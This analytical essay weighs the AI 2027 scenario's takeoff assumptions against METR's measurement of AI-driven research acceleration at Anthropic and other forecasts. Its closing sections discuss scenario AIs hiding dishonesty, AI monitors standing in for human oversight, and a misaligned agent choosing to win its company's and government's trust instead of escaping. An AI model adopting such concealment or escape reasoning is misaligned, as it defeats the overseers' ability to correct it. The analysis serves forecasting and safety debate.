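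Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. The classic equations reach infinity in a finite time because they let improvements feed back continuously. If each trip takes a fixed time, only finitely many fit into a year and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because such an equation can grow doubly exponentially, with the exponent itself growing exponentially.

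Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time. If rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, they add up to two years, and even a fixed gain per round is enough. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length has no limit, and growth can't reach infinity in a finite time however fast the gains per round increase.

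A company could shorten its rounds by using some of its efficiency gains to train faster. Suppose software becomes four times as efficient with each new model. The company could use a factor of two to cut a 12-week training run to six weeks, and the other factor of two to train with twice as much effective computing. The following runs would take three weeks, then a week and a half. Ord describes a similar, earlier proposal by Daniel Eth and Davidson, and notes that they expected the time per generation to reach a minimum eventually. Companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

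A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but can still allow a very fast takeoff. With a minimum of three weeks, a company completes about 17 rounds a year. If each round doubled the AI's abilities, they would improve more than 100,000-fold in a year. So retraining time is a strong objection to what the formula predicts for the final weeks, but a weaker one to a takeoff of about a year. It matters most near the beginning, when a three-month training run takes up a large part of the schedule.

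Ord thinks progress in an intelligence explosion might start at the exponential rate of human research, then accelerate as automation shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate, and later level off as the AI nears a ceiling. Ord does not find the end of acceleration reassuring, since a steady tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of progress each year.

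He also warns against reading too much into measurements. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued forever. Whether progress looks linear or exponential can also depend on the scale. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Even an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would mean only that an AI completes that kind of task with perfect reliability. The AI could still learn slowly or lack creativity. A fast-rising time horizon therefore need not mean that the AI's research ability is rising as fast, which weakens one link in the argument for a fast takeoff.

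### The AI Futures Model

The model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 treats coding and research taste separately, in three stages, instead of using one value of r for all software progress.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. To estimate when this will happen, the model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to a length that the forecasters guessed would be enough. It then adjusts the date for slower growth in computing and staff, AI's help with research along the way, and the possibility that longer tasks get easier to master.

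The second stage lasts until AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when chips for experiments are scarce, how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

In the third stage, AIs do all the research and improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence. The fastest takeoffs usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. Three parameters largely decide whether this happens:

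- how much more the best human researchers get out of an experiment than the median ones do
- how quickly AI's taste improves as training computing and algorithms improve
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find

With Lifland's median settings, there is no taste-only singularity, because each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. That corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple model. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

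Most of the difference from AI 2027 comes from the second parameter. The AI Futures Project estimated it from how quickly AIs have moved through the human range on various measures, such as how long they took to go from average to expert performance. This gives the model a basis in data that AI 2027's takeoff forecast lacked. But nobody has measured research taste itself this way, and it could improve faster or slower than the skills that have been measured.

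A takeoff can succeed in the model even when the doublings from taste alone slow down, because the company keeps adding chips and better coding still helps a little. The results vary widely, and the fastest simulations go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months. The model's estimated chance of superintelligence following the automated coder was 26% within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with building chips and expanding the economy. When the starting point is AI 2027's superhuman coder instead, the model's estimated chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median was 38%. The scenario's pace is therefore faster than this forecast's median but well within its range.

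In 35% of simulations where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, doublings shorten faster than they do in AI 2027, about twice the overall share. The model links early automation to a faster takeoff because some of its parameters speed up progress both before and after automation. Kokotajlo was unsure about this link because companies will have far more chips if automation comes later, which could make the takeoff faster. He also trusted the model less for takeoff than for arrival dates, and thought that arguments about how to model a takeoff mattered more for now than better estimates of the parameters.

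### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He expects very rapid progress, but no runaway acceleration without a major conceptual breakthrough. He later called the estimate a tentative calibration in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, citing evidence that each OpenAI researcher was using 124 times as many tokens as before but running only 1.6 times as many experiments.

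Going by those two numbers, experiments grew roughly as the 0.1 power of tokens, since 124^0.1 is about 1.6. At that rate, doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. If q in the condition q × r > 1 is 0.1, and r is 1.4 as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the product is 0.14. The loop is then about seven times too weak, which is within Naam's range. His conclusion can hold even if r is not low, as long as extra AI work adds little to research.

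A value of 0.1 or 0.2 for r itself would be hard to defend. Software efficiency has been doubling about 2.7 times a year, while AI companies' staff has grown two- or threefold (1 to 1.6 doublings). If r were 0.2, that much progress would have required research effort to double 13 times a year. Such a low value is defensible only if growing computing power produced nearly all the software progress of recent years.

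The weakest step in the check is using tokens as a measure of labour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* cites the same OpenAI report as saying that, by mid-August, agents were doing the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher worked. Even if agents had done nothing at the start of the year, total labour would have grown only about fourfold. With a 1.6-fold rise in experiments, q would then be about 0.33, and the loop would be about two times too weak rather than seven.

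That figure could be too low for fully automated research, because human researchers still directed the work and often had to step in. Counting experiments also misses any improvement in their quality. But if OpenAI's researchers had more chips in August, some of the extra experiments came from the chips rather than the agents, and q would be lower. OpenAI cautioned that available computing power may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run. The data support Naam's view that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they cannot show that it was five to ten times too weak or that it will remain so after full automation. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains so far fall short of the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

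Naam's second argument is against the assumption that doubling the number of AI copies doing research doubles the speed of progress. He objects even more to Chan and colleagues' estimate that it makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments he reviewed, adding agents helped less and less on harder problems, and the gains grew at best with the logarithm of the number of agents. If research worked that way, going from a million agents to a billion would make it only 1.5 times as fast, and the growing difficulty of new discoveries would soon outweigh that gain.

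These experiments mostly show how well many copies of one model solve a given problem. A research programme can divide many problems among the copies, and in the feedback loop each generation of models is also smarter than the last. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but as Naam notes, the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. His evidence is stronger against a takeoff driven by more agents than against one driven by better research taste, which the AI Futures Project considers the kind most likely to be fast.

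Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out, since every estimate of r above already allows for it. The article also describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics because AIs can check their answers and practise thousands of times in both fields. Patel points out that AIs went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He adds that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do roughly 50 times as much work per week as a person. His argument makes full automation more plausible, but q × r could still be 1 or lower even with 50 times as much labour.

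Better estimates of both numbers would require data that only AI companies have. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making the companies report how they split research spending among human staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers.

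## How much AI is speeding up AI research in practice

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic let them examine some of its internal data. METR's best guess, published on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was now the main reason.

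### What METR could see and publish

METR received test scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, code statistics and figures for spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), which quotes the assessment at length, reports that Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

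Anthropic could also redact anything not already public. The full assessment ran to about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

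According to the main published figure, Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain overall and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, it reported a less than twofold speed-up. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the company's private numbers, and Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share offering that it has passed the twofold threshold.

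### What the index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds benchmarks that are not public, as Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* explains.

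As a rule of thumb, five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time. That length grows eightfold in a year at 15 points a year and about fiftyfold at 1.9 times that rate, so a doubled rate on the index does not mean that the models are twice as capable.

The index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned messier work may not have sped up as much. The index can also miss progress. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's mathematics scores had not accelerated much, even as AI was solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

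METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a figure near two. Three internal models, which finished training between July and October, were important to this result. With public models alone, the scores could instead reflect a single jump in early 2026, when Anthropic introduced the much larger Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate.

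Ord objects that part of the rise is a one-off gain of the kind that larger training runs usually bring. Allowing for it reduces the figure from 1.9 to about 1.4. Rodriguez calls this a fair point about the scores, but she also cites a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who said METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. That may be true, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it.

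Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, since its acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, and METR accepted that this was possible. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the idea with public data, expecting to undermine METR's result, but ended up convinced that the result was right. Ord's figure of 1.4 and METR's figure of 2 are both compatible with the published evidence, and even 1.4 would be a large change for a company whose progress had been steady.

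### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

The timing suggests that AI contributed, though not from the beginning. The rate changed in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it could confidently attribute the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research. METR also thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. AI's share must therefore have grown quickly during 2026. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work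 from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

Benchmark progress can also accelerate without automation of research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the more recent acceleration, but left open how much of it came from AI. METR's 80% figure is the hardest of its main numbers to verify because most of the reasoning behind it is redacted.

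### Why twelvefold productivity can mean a doubled pace

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

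Self-reported speedups are weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticized a staff survey of this kind for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. That same month, METR wrote of its own survey on AI use that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The best-known example of people misjudging their own speedup is METR's randomized trial in early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

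AI has improved a great deal since then, and METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers. They listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial found speed-ups of only about 4–20%. METR considered these estimates too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. In February 2026, METR said the spread of AI tools had made such experiments harder to run.

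People may also mean different things by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition of the fourfold gain reported in an earlier survey. Under this definition, AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have everyone do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AIs were that useful at the time. A researcher who needs only two charts but makes 12 in the time one used to take might report a twelvefold gain, even if AI is far from making them four times as productive by this definition.

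Another estimate is based on code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that the increase still implies that researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. For example, if coding has a third of the weight in research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles research output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

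Even an accurate figure for productivity would not be the speed-up of AI progress. Labour uplift measures how much more work researchers get done. It speeds up software progress by less, because experiments need chips, and overall progress by less again, because roughly half of that has come from more computing power. The table shows how fast overall progress would be if chips and labour had equal weights in software research, and computing power kept growing at its usual rate:

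| Labour uplift | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 900 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 15.5 |

A twelvefold labour uplift is therefore compatible with progress at about twice the old pace, and METR described the surveys as consistent with a doubling. If better research judgement also makes experiments more informative, an uplift smaller than the staff's figure would be enough to double the pace.

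### From METR's estimate to a forecast

The AI Futures Project reacted within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase gives about the same number:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would give 1.24 to 2.6, and Ord's 1.4 would give 1.32.

Lifland and colleagues stressed that a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the table's terms, that speed-up would require a labour uplift of about six at an elasticity of 1 and about ten at 0.7. At 0.5, no amount of extra labour would be enough.

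They also calculated that an overall speed-up of 1.7 put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. It is safer to say that reality was roughly on schedule, because the comparison depends on how one converts the scenario's multipliers, which cover only software, into a pace for overall progress. If software accounts for half of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that software is improving 2.4 times as fast. In AI 2027, AI made work on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 5 times as fast in March 2027. If the multiplier rose exponentially between those dates, it passed 2.4 around July 2026, which would put Anthropic about three months behind the scenario in October.

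The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions since AI 2027. In December 2025, its new model moved the medians for the automated coder later, to late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. About three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than expected, and Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one.

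The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, all the forecasters, including Lifland, whose median had been around 2030, thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

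Their November standard for a superhuman AI researcher is looser than the one in AI 2027. It requires roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated its arrival in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
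| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes a self-sustaining software loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

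The last method gives a later date if its simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. The first four methods don't include further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. Those dates could also be too early if staff exaggerate their gains or the last research tasks are the hardest to automate.

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of the methods rely on data from one company over about a year. The February date also comes from keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate, which treats that estimate as exact and relies on a small, unusually fast subset of the simulations. Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

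A forecaster who gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance should also consider that the measurement might be wrong. Suppose an assessment like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if the true figure were much lower. The 4% would then rise only to 25%. These error rates are invented, and the forecasting model may simply have been too conservative. Lifland and colleagues examined several ways the model could have been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

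Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though some by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warned against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said METR's assessment made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely.

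### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

The strongest evidence against the fastest forecasts comes from how AI performs in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He found that AI could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions, impossible requests and faulty tools.

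On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Mythos Preview could handle tasks of about four hours at the same success rate in early 2026. Naam calculated that estimates based on the capabilities index were 33 times too high for the OpenAI tasks and 41 times too high for the Google tasks. The original AI 2027 forecast was more than 100 times too high.

Some gap was expected because METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Naam also accepts that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. More importantly, he found that the gap widened between June and October, as the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend predicted.

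This growth rate could understate progress, because people choose which tasks to give AI and probably hand over harder and vaguer ones as it improves. The success rate on "one-hour tasks" could then stay flat even if AI had become much better at the one-hour tasks people gave it six months earlier. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same, but it leaves out most of the messiness of real work.

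Short task lengths are also compatible with METR's finding. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone. One described giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which worked. That can save a lot of time even if most attempts fail, as long as a person can quickly spot the good ones. Under full automation, no person catches the failures, so a project with 20 steps that each succeed 80% of the time would succeed about 1% of the time. Naam's evidence is therefore a better argument against a superhuman AI researcher in early 2027 than against a doubled pace in late 2026.

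Google DeepMind's account is harder to reconcile with METR's. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published by Decrypt in October 2026, reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

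Google's leaders sounded more excited. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

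Some of the conflict may come from wording. A company can release models more often without its capability index rising faster, and "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. The situation could also have changed between October and late November. But the October finding came from measurements, and the later statements came without published figures, so the October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes new figures. That finding also shows that having AI write most of the code is not enough to accelerate progress.

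Anthropic and Google may both be right about themselves. Anthropic may have better research agents or use them more heavily, or it may have been catching up. The scenario in AI 2027 requires only one leading company to accelerate. However, if the effect came from general AI ability, a lab with similarly capable models should soon see it too.

### Can AI judge research?

The scenario's later multipliers depend on AI's research taste. Two tests from 2026 bear on this skill, and they give different impressions.

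Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran them so that differences in coding skill would not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 human experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

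In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would average 50% and would reach 60% about one time in 25. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although these models are much stronger on other tests.

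A model in TasteVal can run an experiment, see the result and adjust its plan, and researchers can measure the outcome. In TASTE, by contrast, a model has to predict which untested idea experts will prefer. Experts often disagree about such choices, so a low score could partly reflect a difference of opinion. Even so, a research organization has to make many such decisions, such as which problem deserves a year of work.

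TasteVal is the more direct evidence for a takeoff, because AI research mostly involves experiments with measurable results. In AI 2027, the superintelligent AI researcher gets about ten times as much out of its experiments as the best human. If TasteVal's trend continued, AI's multiple would rise from 2.3 to 10 in about six months. But TasteVal covers eight contained tasks, and nobody has shown that AI's advantage carries over to a large research programme, where a mistake about what to study can waste months of computing.

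### From twofold to 25-fold

METR's estimate corresponds to a software multiplier of roughly 2.4. AI 2027 assigns a multiplier of 25 to a superhuman AI researcher and 250 to a superintelligent one. On a logarithmic scale, 2.4 is about 27% of the way from no speed-up (a multiplier of 1) to 25, and about 16% of the way to 250.

Progress at this level provides little evidence about how easily labour can replace chips, which largely determines whether the later multipliers are possible. With a labour uplift of 4, the overall speed-up is between 1.3 and 1.5 at all three elasticities in the table, a difference far too small to detect in METR's data. With an uplift of 900, it ranges from 1.5 to 15.5. A speed-up of 1.7 counts against the most pessimistic assumption, an elasticity of 0.5 with no gain from better experiments, but it is consistent both with progress levelling off at three times the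 old pace and with it reaching fifteen times.

METR looked for shortages of computing power, data and new algorithmic ideas, and found no significant evidence that any of them would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. A shortage that matters only when AI does nearly all the research would also be hard to detect while people still direct the research.

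The timing is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast the speed-up is growing. If software accounts for half of progress, a 25-fold software multiplier makes overall progress 13 times as fast. Suppose the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially. A rise from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November means that this part doubled every 3.3 months. At that rate it would reach 12, for an overall speed-up of 13, around the start of 2028. If the May figure was really 1.4, the doubling time is 7.4 months and the date is mid-2029. METR's estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish these two cases using measurements only six months apart.

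## What changes in the scenario if takeoff is slower or copies are fewer

At the slow end of the AI Futures Project's range, takeoff is five times slower than in AI 2027. Automated coding would still arrive in March 2027, but superintelligence would come at the end of 2030 instead of December 2027. If each copy also needed far more computing power than expected, OpenBrain might have a few thousand AI researchers rather than hundreds of thousands. These changes would invalidate some of the scenario's conclusions, but not those that depend on other assumptions.

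### What a three-month lead is worth

A rival that is three months behind is where the leader was three months ago, so the gap between them is the progress the leader has made since. If AI makes software research twice as fast, the leader has made 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 years of ordinary progress. If AI makes research 50 times as fast, the leader has made 12.5 years of ordinary progress.

In the takeoff forecast, going from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher takes four years of human-only progress, and reaching the superintelligent AI researcher takes another 19. A lead worth half a year of progress therefore separates two versions of much the same system, while one worth 12.5 years could separate two very different systems. The 12.5-year figure assumes that research was 50 times as fast for the whole three months. If the multiplier rose exponentially from 12.5 times to 50 times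 over that period, the lead would be worth about 6.8 years.

One company can pull far ahead only if AI speeds up research a great deal. The absolute number of copies matters less than who has more chips, because a model that needs more chips per copy is a problem for every company. In August 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10%. AI makes research 25 times as fast at OpenBrain and 10 times as fast at DeepCent.

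Even a lead of 12.5 years of progress may be brief. If the rival follows the same path, it stays three calendar months behind and catches up three months after the leader reaches a ceiling. The leader has to turn its advantage into something more lasting before then. Lifland suggested on AXRP that the leader might buy chips from companies with weaker AI, since the chips would be worth more to the company with the best models. It might also become the government's preferred supplier.

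AI 2027 has a single front-runner partly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the authors began writing in early 2024. Lifland now expects a closer race, since no company has most of the computing power. He thinks a closer race would make it harder for one company to seize control or keep its best models secret, but it could also intensify the competition.

Having several companies might not spread power very widely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three top models, so that roughly ten minds would decide almost everything. Running ten thousand copies of each model instead of a million would not change that number.

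### What stolen weights are worth

In the story, Chinese agents steal Agent-2 in February 2027, taking it in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. DeepCent was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and by August 2027 it is two months behind. The theft matters because it keeps the race so close that OpenBrain's committee fears OpenBrain will lose its lead if it pauses, though the theft never puts China ahead.

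Stolen weights start going out of date immediately. DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. A thief that starts level with the leader and moves at half its pace is three months behind after six months, however fast the leader is going. If the leader's progress multiplier is 2, those three months equal half a year of ordinary progress, and if it is 50, they equal 12.5 years. So a fast takeoff makes a stolen model more useful but also makes it obsolete sooner. To win a fast race, the thief would need enough chips to keep up or a second theft near the end.

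If each copy needed 100 times as many chips, a government with a tenth of the world's supply could still run thousands of copies, but a criminal group with a few rented servers might not be able to run any.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, worries about a theft in the middle of a takeoff. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, a company that saw its AI going wrong might have a lot to lose by stopping, because China could steal the same AI and carry on. This concern applies whenever a company might need to stop and a rival could continue with what it stole, even without a 50-fold speed-up.

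### Time for safety research and for governments

In AI 2027, Agent-4 arrives six months after Agent-3. At a fifth of the pace, OpenBrain's safety team would have two and a half years to study Agent-3 before Agent-4 arrived. It could try more training methods, and outside researchers could check its results. The conclusion that OpenBrain must solve alignment within months therefore depends on a fast takeoff. It also depends on OpenBrain having a close rival, because a company with no competitors could pause for as long as it liked.

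The slowdown ending leaves little time for alignment work. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors had trouble writing a realistic version that would end well even if alignment took longer than two or three months, because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were so hard to justify. In the published version, OpenBrain's new approach happens to work, but the company doesn't have time to make sure of that before relying on it.

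OpenBrain loses its lead when it replaces Agent-4, then regains it because the US government shuts down the projects of five American competitors and has most of their chips sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Lifland summarized this ending as "we barely got by".

More time would not guarantee success, because OpenBrain's training would still reward answers that only look honest. Years of extra testing would help only if researchers could tell whether a model had become honest or just better at hiding its dishonesty.

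A slower takeoff would also change what governments could do. The nine months between automated coding and superintelligence would become 45, long enough for a US presidential election and a midterm, and slightly longer than the roughly 40 months the European Union took to get its AI Act from proposal to entry into force. In the story, the White House is still drawing up contingency plans in August 2027. In October, two months before superintelligence, it sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain.

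Governments can respond only to what they know about. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret from nearly everyone, and the public first hears of Agent-4 from a whistleblower. A slow takeoff gives secrets more time to leak and competitors more time to release similar models, but a government could still waste the extra time if it has no way to measure what the companies have built.

### A hundredth of the copies

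Suppose research speed is always proportional to a fixed power of the number of AI workers. AI 2027 estimates that 30 times as many workers would make research 3 times as fast, so the power is ln 3 / ln 30, or about 0.323. With 100 times fewer copies, research would be 100^0.323 ≈ 4.4 times slower.

Some tasks do divide cleanly among copies, such as checking separate pieces of software for security flaws. For those, 100 times fewer copies do 100 times less work. The table compares the two cases, and also applies the low and high ends of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% range for the value of 30 times as many workers:

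| Reduction in copies | Research slows by, if 30 times the workers give 3 times the speed | If they give 1.5 times | If they give 6 times | Work on cleanly divided tasks falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 100 times | 4.4 | 1.7 | 11 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 9.3 | 2.3 | 38 | 1,000 |

If every multiplier in the takeoff forecast were 4.4 times lower, the ten-month takeoff would last nearly four years. At the ends of the range, it would last about a year and a half or almost ten years. So if the forecast overestimates the number of copies by a factor of 100, the takeoff would no longer be fast, but it would probably still lead to superintelligence.

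The rule is less reliable for larger cuts, because labour eventually becomes scarcer than chips. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.83, the value that fits AI 2027's estimates, the CES formula implies that successive tenfold cuts from 900 times today's labour slow research by factors of 1.7, 2.2 and 2.8. The first two cuts together slow it by a factor of 3.8, close to the 4.4 above.

Fewer copies would make a larger difference to hacking. US officials in the story value Agent-2 because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. With a hundredth as many copies, a one-day search would take more than three months, and defenders might fix the weakness first.

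Political influence needs far fewer copies. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5 in November 2027, and a hundredth of that would still provide seven for every member of Congress. Even with a hundredth of the copies, people still couldn't supervise the AIs by reading everything they write. If 2,000 copies of Agent-3 each produced 300 words a second, it would take 150,000 people reading four words a second around the clock to keep up, so OpenBrain would still have to rely on other AIs as monitors.

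The number of copies also affects whether an AI would try to escape. Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain because, as Lifland explained on AXRP, the leading companies control most of the chips, so an escaped AI would struggle to improve as fast as the ones it left behind. It would do better to win the trust of the company and then of the government.

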